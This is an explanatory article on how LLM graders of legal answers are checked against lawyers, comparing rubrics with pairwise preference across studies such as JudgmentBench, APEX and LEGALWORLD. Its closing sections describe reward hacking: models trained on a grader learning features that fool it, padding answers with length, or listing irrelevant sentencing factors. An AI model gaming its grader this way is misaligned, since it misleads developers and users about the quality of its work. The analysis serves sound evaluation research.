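A rubric divides the work into parts and also tells the grader what a good answer contains. Nagl describes a study that helps separate these effects, using 205 student scripts from four US law-school finals. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it did not. Asking GPT-5 for a separate score on each element of the rubric brought no further improvement, so the gain in these exams came from the rubric's content.

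*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a finance benchmark, shows a larger gain from a rubric, but not how much of that gain came from splitting the score. A grader scored spreadsheets that models had built for tasks such as valuing a company. Its scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.20 without a rubric and 0.63 with one. Without the rubric, the grader gave a single score from 0 to 100, following instructions written by someone with no financial expertise. The rubric added both expert content and separate categories. The experts graded only 20 of the models' spreadsheets, so both correlations are imprecise. Even with the rubric, the grader scored the models' work higher than the experts did.

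Clearer small questions may also make graders agree more with one another without making them agree more with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave five graders a rubric for news summaries that was split into smaller criteria. The graders still gave one score for each quality, and their alpha fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556. Rewriting the criteria on which the graders disagreed most raised alpha to 0.069 above its original level, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. LEGIT's comparison with the single scale measures only how much graders agree with one another, so it does not show whether smaller questions bring them closer to people.

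### Agreement on the parts and judgment of the whole

Lawyers may agree on every criterion and still disagree about whether the advice is good. Suppose an answer to the sales manager with the non-compete clause states the legal test, explains that the statewide limit may be too broad, and describes what a court could order. It then advises her to take the new job without telling her employer. Two lawyers mark every criterion met, but one considers the advice practical and the other reckless.

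In a Polish study that Nagl reviews, models wrote three judgments for the exam of the country's public-procurement appeals board. A grader given the examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis scored them 85 to 90 out of 100, but the committee itself gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

Defenders of splitting can reply that weights and negative criteria can express this judgment, but the penalties must be large enough. If the sales manager's rubric has eight criteria worth +5 each and the reckless answer meets them all, it scores 40 ÷ 40, or 1. Adding a criterion worth −10, the largest penalty PRBench allows, for advising her to take the job in secret lowers the score to 0.75, which is still good. A penalty of −40 would lower it to zero.

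Krumdick and colleagues use a stricter rule in their finance rubrics, where certain basic errors, such as using the wrong fiscal year, give the whole spreadsheet a zero. A legal rubric could do the same for an answer that would make the client miss a deadline.

The reply works for faults that the rubric writer foresees and lawyers consider equally serious. According to Nagl, the literature on German exams recommends defining fundamental errors in advance, but examiners disagree about which errors should fail a script. If one lawyer would give the secret job move a weight of −40 and another would leave it out of the rubric, the disagreement won't show in their marks once someone else has set the weight.

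Splitting can also count one mistake several times. In the insurance case, an answer that gets the cause of death wrong may also be wrong about whether the event was external, whether the policy covered it and whether the insurer must pay. German examination law forbids examiners to penalize the same error twice, so Nagl proposes judging later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision. LEGIT instead compares every step with the court's conclusion. Two lawyers can agree on all these marks and still think the total is too harsh for a single factual mistake.

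Researchers can test whether a rubric's weights reflect lawyers' view of the whole answer by collecting both rubric scores and preferences, as JudgmentBench did.

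## Asking lawyers which of two answers is better

In a pairwise comparison, a lawyer reads two answers to the same question and chooses the better one, without scoring either. Many studies don't allow ties, so a lawyer who finds the two answers equally good still has to pick one. Over many lawyers, such choices split about evenly.

Asking lawyers which of two answers is better removes the effect of differences in strictness, because a strict lawyer and a generous one can choose the same answer even if they would score it differently. But their choice doesn't show how good that answer is, as a lawyer can prefer the less harmful of two bad memos.

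### From choices to a ranking

Researchers usually turn choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a positive number, its strength, and assumes that

**probability that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)**

Suppose lawyers compare three answers to the sales manager's question about her non-compete clause, with 30 choices for each pair:

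| Pair | First answer wins | Second answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 10 |
| B and C | 20 | 10 |
| A and C | 24 | 6 |

Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly. A should beat B in 4 ÷ (4 + 2) of their comparisons, or 20 out of 30, and C in 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 24 out of 30. Real choices rarely fit so neatly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Papers usually report the logarithms of the strengths, shifted so that they add up to zero. In this example, those are 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C.

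The model can rank answers that nobody compared directly. Without the last row of the table, A would still be twice as strong as B, and B twice as strong as C, so A should beat C 80 percent of the time. The model also accounts for the strength of each answer's opponents. A fourth answer with B's strength of 2 would win a third of its comparisons if it faced only A, while B would win two thirds if it faced only C.

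The ranking can't show whether even the best answer is fit to send to a client, because doubling every strength changes none of the probabilities. The model also assumes that quality lies on a single scale. If most lawyers preferred A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its practical advice and C to A for its clarity, no set of strengths could reproduce all three preferences.

### The case for comparison in law

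The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they assign a value to one thing alone. Supporters of comparison add that experienced lawyers recognize persuasive force and strategic judgment when they see them, but find it hard to list in advance what these consist of. A rubric gives credit only for what its writer thought of. Researchers who split answers into small questions do so to leave less room for the lawyer's judgment, but supporters of comparison see that judgment as what the research should capture.

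*JudgmentBench*, which researchers at Stanford built with Harvey and the data company Snorkel AI, compares the two methods. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three intended levels of quality, then checked which method put them in the intended order. This gave them a standard of quality that came from neither method. Court outcomes would be an unreliable standard because a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

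They took 30 tasks from Harvey's BigLaw Bench, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting questions for jurors, along with Harvey's expert-written rubrics of 2 to 26 criteria. They had Claude write 50 answers to each task at each of three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The prompt set the same level for all six qualities it listed: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take positions, and attention to ambiguity. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience judged the differences between levels realistic for the work of junior lawyers.

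The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. Snorkel AI recruited 40 of them, and the other 11 volunteered from two large US law firms. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs. Lawyers switched methods after each task, so none used both on the same task.

| | Comparison | Rubric |
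|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

When lawyers score answers with a rubric, a pair is in the intended order if the better answer gets the higher score, and a tie counts as half. Random guessing would put 50 percent of pairs in the intended order with either method.

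Comparison looks almost perfect by rank correlation because that measure pools the judgments of about 17 lawyers per task. If each lawyer independently follows the intended order 66.9 percent of the time, the majority of 17 follows it about 93 percent of the time. In a talk published by Snorkel AI, Russell Yang, the paper's first author, points out that even lawyers who are right 51 percent of the time would bring the correlation to 1 if there were enough of them. Pooling rubric scores helps only if the rubric gives points for the intended differences.

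The 12.7-point gap between 66.9 and 54.2 percent is therefore a better guide to how informative one lawyer's judgment is. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 6.7 to 18.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But a lawyer comparing two answers still contradicted the intended order about a third of the time.

#### Why the rubrics did worse

Most criteria did not distinguish between the levels. Excellent and intermediate answers earned the same points in 75.4 percent of single-criterion comparisons. The excellent answer earned more in 14.1 percent and fewer in 10.5 percent. For example, if a criterion requires a memo to mention a deadline, a memo that explains the deadline well earns the same credit as one that barely refers to it.

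This fits the view that rubrics miss what experts recognize, but the problem may be limited to these particular rubrics. The researchers examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 67 matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. The rubrics may have included few criteria for nuance or willingness to take a position. Yang accepts that a full answer would require comparing preferences with the best possible rubrics.

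The intended order may also be wrong for some pairs. If an "excellent" answer misses a clause that an "intermediate" one finds, a rubric is right to score the "excellent" answer lower, but the study counts this as a failure of the rubric. Snorkel AI and its partners list prompting among the study's limitations. Their prompt raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo can be deep but imprecise. The prompt may also have left stylistic cues that lawyers could notice without engaging with the law.

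The researchers tried mixed profiles, in which an answer could be excellent in some qualities and intermediate in others. Comparison again followed the intended order more often than rubrics did, in 58 percent of pairs versus 45 percent. GPT-5.4 was the only rater in this experiment, so the results don't show how lawyers would choose.

#### How much of it was length

The typical excellent answer was twice as long as the intermediate one, and in 99.3 percent of comparisons the answer of higher intended quality was also the longer one. Lawyers departed from the intended order too often to have simply been picking the longer answer. To find out how much length mattered, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons with the excellent answer unchanged and the weaker one rewritten by Claude to be longer. The lawyers then preferred the excellent answer 43.7 percent of the time,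 down from 70.3 percent.

The researchers split the original preference into two parts by assuming that length helped the excellent answer in the first round as much as it hurt it in the second:

**first round = 50% + length + everything else**

**second round = 50% − length + everything else**

Length accounts for an estimated 13.3 points of the excellent answers' original lead over a coin toss, or about 66 percent, and everything else accounts for 7.0 points. If the answers were equally long, lawyers would choose the excellent one about 57 percent of the time. The share of the lead due to everything else is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 6 to 57 percent.

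These figures don't prove that lawyers are biased toward long answers, since a longer memo may cover more exceptions and the rewritten answers may have improved in substance. The repeat round also covered only comparisons, so it doesn't show whether comparison would still beat the rubrics if all answers were equally long.

Agreement also varied with experience. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the intended answer 74.3 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent for those with 20 years or more. The senior group had only seven members, so the difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, the lawyers whose judgment a law firm values most are the least likely to agree with the intended order.

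#### What JudgmentBench says about graders

The researchers asked eight language models to make the same judgments, and all eight followed the intended order more often when comparing answers than when grading with a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 followed it in 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 66.9 percent for the lawyers. But a grader that always chose the longer answer would reach about 99 percent, so Claude's higher score doesn't show that it grades better than a lawyer.

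For validation, the useful figures are the rank correlations between a grader's order and the lawyers' order:

| Grader | By comparison | By rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.375 | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.611 | 0.242 |

Both graders were closer to the lawyers when they compared answers, and GPT-5.4-mini was closer than GPT-5.4. One possible reason is that the graders and the lawyers responded to the same surface features. The researchers predicted each rater's choices from word count, sentence length, headings and similar features. The predictions scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

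Deductions explain much of GPT-5.4's trouble with rubrics. On average, it gave excellent answers more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 versus 9.4), but it also deducted more from them (3.0 versus 1.9), so their net score was slightly lower. Without deductions, it ranked the excellent answer above the intermediate one in 83 percent of tasks instead of 37 percent. Longer answers may have given it more to penalize. Removing the lawyers' deductions made little difference, so a study of this kind of grader should validate negative criteria separately.

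JudgmentBench doesn't provide a usable baseline for how often lawyers agree when comparing two answers. Because every answer had 50 versions, two lawyers judged the same pair only three times. When lawyers judged different versions of the same task and levels, their choices matched 55.3 percent of the time. If each lawyer independently chose the better answer 66.9 percent of the time, their choices would be expected to match 55.7 percent of the time (0.669² + 0.331²).

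### Sixteen contracts professors

For the Stanford-led study *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen contracts professors from fourteen US law schools. The professors submitted questions that students ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40. The professors and two Google systems then wrote short answers, with the systems' answers about 90 words long. In 2,918 blinded comparisons, the professors chose which of two answers they would rather give to a student, and they never judged their own.

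The professors preferred a system's answer to a colleague's about 75 percent of the time. They could also flag any answer as harmful to learning, and flagged 3.5 percent of the systems' answers and 12.1 percent of their colleagues'. The flags add some information that preferences leave out, because a professor can choose the better of two answers and still flag both.

#### How consistent the professors were

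Salinas and colleagues measured how often two professors who saw the same pair of answers chose the same one. They compared this rate with a minimum of |1 − 2p|, where p is the share of professors who preferred the system's answer in that pair. Agreement was well above the minimum, which they take as a sign of a shared professional standard.

But agreement can't fall below this minimum, and can exceed it even if every professor chooses at random. When four professors split two against two, the minimum is zero, yet two of the six pairs of professors agree, which is 33 percent. A harder test is to compare agreement with how often two professors would agree if each independently preferred the system's answer at the average rate. The last column shows this expected agreement, estimated from the win rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system used in the agreement analysis.

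| Type of question | Two professors agree | Expected if they choose independently |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 77% | 62–65% |
| Recall of a case or code | 68% | 65% |
| Recall of doctrine | 65% | 62–65% |
| Hypothetical cases | 65% | 62% |

By this test, agreement is clearly higher than expected only on policy questions, such as why contract law disfavors punitive damages. These questions have no single correct answer, so people would expect lawyers to differ most on them. The test may be too strict, however, because it treats the professors' common preference for Gemini's answers as a habit, when that preference may reflect a shared view of what makes an answer good.

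#### Style and substance

The researchers also tested whether writing style could explain the preference for the systems' answers. They measured seven features of each answer, including length, structure, readability and confidence of tone, and used the differences between two answers to predict which one a professor would choose. Professors were more likely to choose longer answers and less likely to choose answers that were easier to read or that asked questions and guided the student step by step.

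The systems won more often than these features predicted, so style, as measured, explains only part of their lead. The rest may come from better legal content, as the researchers suggest, or from aspects of style that their word counts and readability formula don't capture. Rewriting all the answers in one style before the comparison would be a stronger test, provided the rewriting didn't change the legal content.

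#### A language model in the professors' place

To rank more systems than the professors had time to judge, the researchers used Llama-4 Maverick as a grader. They validated it on the 754 different pairs that the professors had judged. As in the alternative annotator test, they left out one professor at a time and checked how often that professor and the grader each matched the majority of the others. The grader matched the majority about as often as the professor who matched it most, and more often than most of the other professors.

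Each pair had fewer than four votes on average, so a majority often meant two or three people. The researchers also dropped ties, about 14 percent of the pairs, which removed many of the cases on which professors were divided. Because the professors chose the system's answer over a colleague's about three quarters of the time, a grader could do well on those pairs by recognizing machine-written text and always preferring it. Separate results for pairs where the professors preferred their colleague's answer would show whether a grader was doing this.

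The grader then made 42,652 comparisons, many of them between two language models. The professors had compared only one pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, so the validation supports the ranking of the models much less than it supports the gap between models and professors.

#### Teaching answers and legal advice

Professors choosing an answer for a student have a different task from practitioners judging advice for a client. A student who asks about non-compete clauses benefits from hearing both sides of the argument. A sales manager who has signed one needs to know whether to accept a new job. The professors could prefer an answer that explains the doctrine well but is inadequate for her because it leaves out the risk of a court order. The questions also involved no client documents or filing deadlines. A grader validated on these choices would need to be validated again before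 anyone used it to grade legal advice.

The sample is narrow even as a sample of law teachers. All sixteen participants had taught from the same casebook, and they were the only ones of the sixty invited who accepted. Professors at the fourteen top-ranked law schools made up 38 percent of the participants but 22 percent of those invited.

### GDPval's grader

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers work in 44 occupations, including law. Experts compared models' work with a professional's on 220 public tasks, taking over an hour per comparison. An automated grader built from GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8 percent of the time.

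These percentages allow for ties. A preference for the model's work counts as 1, a preference for the professional's as 0, and a tie as 0.5, and

**agreement = 1 − |first rater's score − second rater's score|**

If an expert prefers the model's work and the grader calls a tie, that counts as half an agreement. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50 percent, so both figures are closer to an uninformative result than they seem.

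The appendix on the grader breaks agreement down by model but gives no figure for lawyers or any other single occupation. Such a figure would be very imprecise because the public set has only five tasks per occupation. Readers who cite 66 against 71 percent as evidence about legal grading are relying on averages over many kinds of work, from nursing to engineering.

The grader agreed with experts most on the work of weaker models, which is easier to tell from a professional's, and less on the work of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues relate the lower agreement on OpenAI models to earlier findings that models favor their own output. They recommend human experts over their grader.

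### What a validator can conclude from each method

| Question about the grader or the answers | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Does the grader prefer the same answers as lawyers? | Yes or no, directly | Only if the rubric reflects lawyers' priorities |
| Which mistakes does the grader make? | Unknown unless lawyers give reasons | Visible criterion by criterion |
| Is an answer good enough to use? | Unknown | Known, if the rubric sets a sound standard |
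| Do qualities outside the rubric count? | Yes | No |

The main objection to comparison is that a preference doesn't show what is wrong with an answer. If a grader and a lawyer choose differently between two memos on the sales manager's contract, the grader may have misread Texas law, overlooked the remedy or penalized the layout, and the developer can't tell which to fix. With a rubric, the developer can see that the grader accepted "ownership" where the lawyer required "possession", and can rewrite the instructions.

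A grader's agreement with lawyers also depends on which pairs of answers the researchers choose. Suppose a grader matches lawyers on 95 percent of easy pairs and 60 percent of close ones. Its overall agreement is 91.5 percent if nine in ten pairs are easy and 77.5 percent if half are. Researchers should report results for close pairs separately and include how often the lawyers agreed with each other on those pairs. They should also show the grader each pair in both orders, because language models can favor an answer because of its position.

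Using both methods is most helpful when their results conflict. If lawyers keep preferring answers with lower rubric scores, the rubric may lack a criterion or give one too much weight, or the lawyers may be responding to length. Asking them to explain their choices would help identify the cause. JudgmentBench suggests a related combination, in which lawyers read the rubric before comparing answers but don't add up points. Yang says his team is also trying to use lawyers' preferences to derive rubrics that reproduce them.

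## What high agreement leaves unproved

A grader can be consistently wrong. In the first version of APEX, the Mercor benchmark, the graders repeated their own marks more than 99 percent of the time, according to Bencheck and colleagues, but their majority mark matched the legal experts' on only 84.3 percent of criteria. The 99 percent figure measures only consistency, so the evidence that the graders were correct is their agreement with the experts, which is only as reliable as the experts' own marks.

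Agreement between different graders is also a form of consistency. Three graders may agree because each detects good legal reasoning, or because all three were trained on similar text and give higher scores to the same features.

### Three graders and three law students

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 30 recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model received the facts and the national law, then had to reason through each case and predict whether the court found a violation. In such cases the court asks whether the state interfered with expression and whether the interference had a basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. One prompt left these steps out, another included an expert's description of them, and a third had the model derive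 them from the court's own guide.

Three senior law students, trained in the court's case law and supervised by an expert, assessed texts from 22 of the cases. For each step, they marked whether the text contained it, compared it with the court's reasoning, and scored its comprehensiveness from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing. They also scored the conciseness of the whole text. Three graders followed the same protocol.

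| | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha among the students | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha among the graders | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Rank correlation with the students' average: GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Raina and colleagues conclude that the graders are reliable but not a valid substitute for people, because they follow a pattern they share with one another but not with the students. The alphas for comprehensiveness fit this conclusion, but on conciseness the graders agreed with one another no more than the students did.

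The researchers attribute the students' low alpha to a narrow range of scores. Most scores were 4 or 5, and the students were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time. But scores this concentrated would often be that close by chance. Suppose two students each give a 5 to 45 percent of the steps, a 4 to 35 percent, a 3 to 15 percent and a 2 to 5 percent, which roughly reproduces the published average and spread for one of the prompts. If they assigned scores at random in these proportions, they would still be within one point of each other 79 percent of the time.

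Agreement on missing steps is even less informative. Pairs of students agreed 97 percent of the time, but the published averages imply only about 13 "missing" marks out of 720. The students disagreed on 11 of the 240 steps, so all three probably never marked the same step missing. The graders matched the students on 96 to 98 percent of steps, and a grader that marked every step as present would have matched them on at least 98 percent.

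### What an average of three students can show

The graders' correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average look poor, but a fourth student might have done no better. If the students' scores correlated with one another at 0.09, the same as their alpha, the earlier formula for averaging experts gives a fourth student a correlation with their average of

**0.09 × √(3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.09)) = 0.14**

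All three graders exceed this. If the students' differences were pure noise, even a grader that gave each step the score it deserved would reach only about 0.48.

The students' scores may have correlated more strongly than 0.09, because alpha counts differences in strictness as disagreement and a correlation does not. If their correlation was 0.23, a fourth student would match GPT-5.5, the best grader, and if it was 0.40, a fourth student would reach 0.52 and beat every grader. The published figures don't settle whether the graders are worse than another student. Raina and colleagues have released the individual ratings, so other researchers can calculate the correlation between the students' scores.

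An average of people who barely agree can still show differences between large groups of texts, because their individual errors partly cancel out. All three students and all three graders put the prompts in the same order:

| Average comprehensiveness | Students | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the steps | 3.95 | 3.61 |
| Prompt with the court's guide | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Prompt with the expert's description | 4.45 | 4.13 |

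Each of the students' averages is based on about 240 scores. Chance would move such an average by only about 0.06 if the scores were independent, and perhaps by twice that if scores on the same case are correlated. The gap of 0.50 between the best and worst prompts is too large to be due to chance. A developer can therefore use these scores to choose a prompt, but they are a poor guide to which of two texts on the same case is better, or to what reward a single text deserves.

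The students and the model graders also ranked the prompts in the same order for different reasons. Without the zeros for missing steps, the gap between the best and worst prompts shrinks from 0.50 to about 0.36 for the students, and from 0.52 to about 0.2 for the graders. Missing steps therefore explain most of the graders' gap but less than half of the students', which comes mainly from the quality of the steps that were present. The students also scored the analysis of necessity lowest under every prompt, whereas the graders scored the legitimate aim lowest under two of them.

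In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, one of the cases, the court accepted a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. Such papers can hide outside messages, and prison staff could not reasonably check large quantities of them. Officially published books do not pose the same problem. A good analysis of necessity needs to explain this practical difference. Both of the model's texts had a section on necessity, but neither included this explanation, and both scored 2.

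We can't use the court's decisions to tell whether the students or the graders were right. The students' comprehensiveness scores barely correlated with whether GPT-5.4 predicted the outcome correctly (0.08). The court found a violation in 77 percent of the cases, so a model could be right that often by always predicting one.

### The right mark for the wrong reason

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found an even wider gap between graders' agreement with one another and their agreement with a lawyer. They trained a classifier to predict violations from the facts of cases before the same court, then used two automatic techniques to extract the passages behind its predictions. A legal expert assessed 30 sets of passages from ten cases, with two sets per case extracted automatically and one chosen by another expert. The assessor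 judged whether each set as a whole supported a finding of violation and whether it was sufficient for one.

Three open models judged the same sets, with and without examples of the expert's judgments on other cases. All three date from 2023 or 2024, so the results don't indicate how well current models would do. The kappas for sufficiency show what the examples changed:

| | No examples | Examples with the expert's brief comments | Examples with polished comments |
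|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and Gemma | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Mixtral and the expert | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Gemma and the expert | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Llama and the expert | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Polishing the comments brought Mixtral and Gemma much closer to each other but left their agreement with the expert almost unchanged. A researcher who compared the graders only with each other would have concluded that the new wording improved their grading.

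The sample is small, and the highest kappa with the expert, Llama's 0.40, has a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. The evidence that Mixtral and Gemma agree more with each other than with the expert is still convincing. With polished comments, the interval for their agreement with each other starts at 0.67, while the intervals for each model's agreement with the expert end at 0.53.

The study used only one expert, so it has no measure of how much lawyers agree with each other, and some of the disagreement may reflect that person's own views. In a pilot, four experts judged whether single passages supported the outcome, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for one technique and 0.53 for the other. But that was a different question, and Namazov and colleagues dropped it from the main study because single passages revealed so little.

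In *Malayevy v. Russia*, the expert and all three graders agreed that the passages did not support a violation. The passages were fragments such as "the city . 6 . on an", and the expert rejected them as random words. Gemma's stated reason, when it was given no examples, was that the passages described a property dispute and eviction, not interference with private or family life. But the article at issue also protects a person's home, and the court did find a violation. Gemma's mark counts as agreement although its reason was legally wrong. The same reasoning could have led to the wrong mark on coherent passages about the eviction.

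Validation studies can look for such cases by having lawyers read a sample of the grader's explanations for marks the lawyers agree with. An explanation may not describe how the grader reached its mark, but if it misstates a legal rule, that is a reason to test the grader on similar answers.

### Leniency

A grader that adds the same number of points to every answer leaves the ranking unchanged, but some answers that should fail will pass. The three graders in the first version of APEX differed enough for this to matter. Compared with the average of the other two graders' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 6.1 points higher, o3's were 0.5 points lower and Claude Sonnet 4's were 5.6 points lower. Gemini's scores were therefore about 7.8 points higher than Claude's on average.

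Leniency on yes-or-no criteria can't be constant, however, because the grader can only add points for criteria that an answer fails. Suppose an answer truly meets a share s of its criteria, which all carry equal weight, and the grader wrongly accepts a share f of the rest:

**graded score = s + f × (1 − s)**

With f at 0.15, a true score of 0.90 becomes 0.915, and a true score of 0.50 becomes 0.575. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.34. The order can change if the grader is more lenient with one model than with another. For example, model A might truly score 0.70 and model B 0.66. If the grader wrongly accepts 10 percent of A's failures and 30 percent of B's, perhaps because B writes more confidently, A gets 0.73 and B 0.76.

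*LEGALWORLD* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) shows how much leniency can vary within one study. It simulates Chinese civil lawsuits from the first consultation to the appeal, with language models playing the clients, lawyers and judges. The 217 human raters, recruited from law schools and legal clinics, made 18,992 ratings of whether each stage followed proper procedure and each role behaved convincingly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same cases with the same 0-to-10 rubric.

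| | Students' average | Grader's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All procedural stages | 8.96 | 8.00 | +0.96 |
| Role of the client | 8.96 | 7.73 | +1.23 |
| Role of the lawyer | 9.04 | 9.19 | −0.15 |
| Role of the judge | 8.93 | 9.48 | −0.55 |

Zuo and colleagues treat the grader's scores as a conservative lower bound on the quality of the simulation. The students did score the procedural stages 0.70 to 1.12 points higher than the grader did, but they scored the simulated lawyers and judges lower, so the bound does not hold for those roles. The students rated the judge the least convincing role and the grader rated it the most convincing, although the students' three averages are very close.

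A developer can correct a constant shift by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, but no single amount works here. Adding 0.96 to every score would raise the judge's score to 10.44 on a ten-point scale. Separate corrections for each role would match the averages but would not make the grader better at recognizing which clients or judges were convincing.

The students' scores are also so uniformly high that closeness to them is weak evidence of good grading. At least 73 percent of their individual ratings were 9 or 10, so a grader that always gave a 9 would be within one point of at least 73 percent of them. The actual grader was within one point of the corresponding human score in 64.4 percent of comparisons.

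### One grader, one prompt and one set of rubrics

GreekBarBench showed that a validation result applies only to the combination of grader and instructions tested, but developers replace graders and rewrite rubrics after validation.

The extended edition of APEX replaced the panel of three graders with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, the most lenient of the three. It also reduced the average rubric from 29.1 criteria to 14.8 by removing criteria from old tasks and adding new tasks with shorter rubrics. The instructions to the grader stayed the same. Bencheck and colleagues say that a single grader is faster and more transparent and maintains high quality, but they report no new comparison with experts' marks to support the change.

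The published 84.3 percent agreement in law therefore comes from a panel that no longer grades the benchmark. On that panel, graders from two other developers could outvote Gemini when it graded too leniently. Gemini now grades alone, and three of the ten models whose answers it marks come from its own developer, Google. The rubrics are also shorter, so one wrong mark in law now changes a task's score by about 7 points, up from about 3.6.

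All six models with published law scores in both versions score higher in the extended edition, by 1.6 to 7.5 points. Three of them now exceed 70 percent, compared with one before, though the six rank in the same order except for one pair. These results are consistent with a more lenient grader, but they don't prove that leniency caused the rise, because the new tasks and shorter rubrics may also have raised the scores. In investment banking, three of the same six models scored lower in the extended edition.

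Mercor might be able to check the new grader without hiring lawyers again. Gemini could mark the answers that the experts marked for the first version, and researchers could calculate how often it agrees with the experts on the criteria that did not change. This would separate the effect of the new grader from the effect of the new rubrics. Lawyers would still need to mark answers to the new tasks.

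Researchers can also check a grader on one task and then use it for another. In LEGALWORLD, the students judged whether the simulation was realistic. Zuo and colleagues then used the same grader to score different models' work as lawyers, including their advice, pleadings and legal reasoning in court. A simulated lawyer can behave realistically and still rely on the wrong statute, so the students' ratings don't validate those scores.

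### Why training asks more of a grader

A grader used to rank models only has to mark the answers they happen to write. If it is used to train a model, the model also learns to write answers that fit the grader's repeated mistakes.

Random grading errors do much less damage than systematic ones. Suppose a grader flips 10 percent of its marks, regardless of the answer's content. An answer that meets 80 percent of its criteria then scores 74 percent on average, and one that meets 40 percent scores 42. The better answer still scores higher, so over many attempts the model learns to give better answers. A grader with 99 percent agreement can do more harm if its few mistakes follow a pattern.

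The following example is hypothetical. One in a thousand of a model's answers contains some feature that always fools the grader, and on all other answers the grader agrees with lawyers 95 percent of the time. A validation study of 200 answers has only an 18 percent chance of including the feature even once. If each round of training doubles the odds that an answer contains it, the results are as follows:

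| Rounds of training | Answers with the feature | Agreement with lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 5 | 3% | 92% |
| 10 | 51% | 47% |

The original validation was accurate for the answers it covered, and the grader's instructions and rubric have not changed, but the model being graded now gives answers unlike the ones in that validation.

A weakness that is harmless when APEX ranks models could become a problem if its rubrics were used to train them. The rubrics don't penalize length, so Bencheck and colleagues worried that models could gain points by writing long answers that mention everything. They found that two models wrote repetitive and partly irrelevant answers on several tasks and still scored well, but length explained only 2 percent of the variation in scores across all answers. This is reassuring about the models they tested. However, using these rubrics as the reward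 in training could encourage a model to try that strategy, and the 2 percent figure doesn't show how well it would work for that model.

#### A reward for sentencing factors

In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a grader's score as part of the reward for a model that predicts prison terms in Chinese criminal cases. The model reads the facts, searches sources such as statutes and sentencing guidelines, lists the factors that affect the sentence, and then predicts its length.

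In one example, a man defrauded a buyer of 50,000 yuan by pretending to own timber. Fraud involving a "large" amount carries up to three years in prison, and a "huge" amount carries three to ten. Under the rules in Hunan province, 50,000 yuan is "huge", but the man had confessed and compensated the victim, and he received three years. A model that mistook the amount for "large" could also arrive at three years, so rewarding it only for the correct prison sentence could reinforce the mistake.

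Chen and colleagues therefore combine two rewards:

**reward = (1 − λ) × outcome + λ × factors**

The outcome is 1 if the predicted sentence falls in the correct one of ten intervals and 0 otherwise. The grader also scores the list of factors from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of that score. If λ were 0.2, a correct sentence with a factor score of 0.5 would receive 0.9, and a wrong sentence with a perfect factor score would receive 0.2.

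Giving the grader's score a low weight may not limit the damage from a bad grader, because the training method can cancel the weight. Chen and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which a model makes several attempts at the same case and learns from how their rewards compare. In its standard form, the method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the spread within the group. If every attempt predicts the correct interval, they all receive the same outcome reward, and subtracting the average removes it. Dividing by the spread then removes the weight λ, which multiplies both the differences and the spread. In those groups, the grader alone determines which attempts the model learns to imitate.

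If a grader of such lists gave credit for every correct factor and didn't penalize irrelevant ones, a model trained on its grades could learn to list confession, compensation and a dozen other factors in every case. Experts who checked the grader on short, careful lists from before the training might miss this flaw.

#### Checking the grader during training

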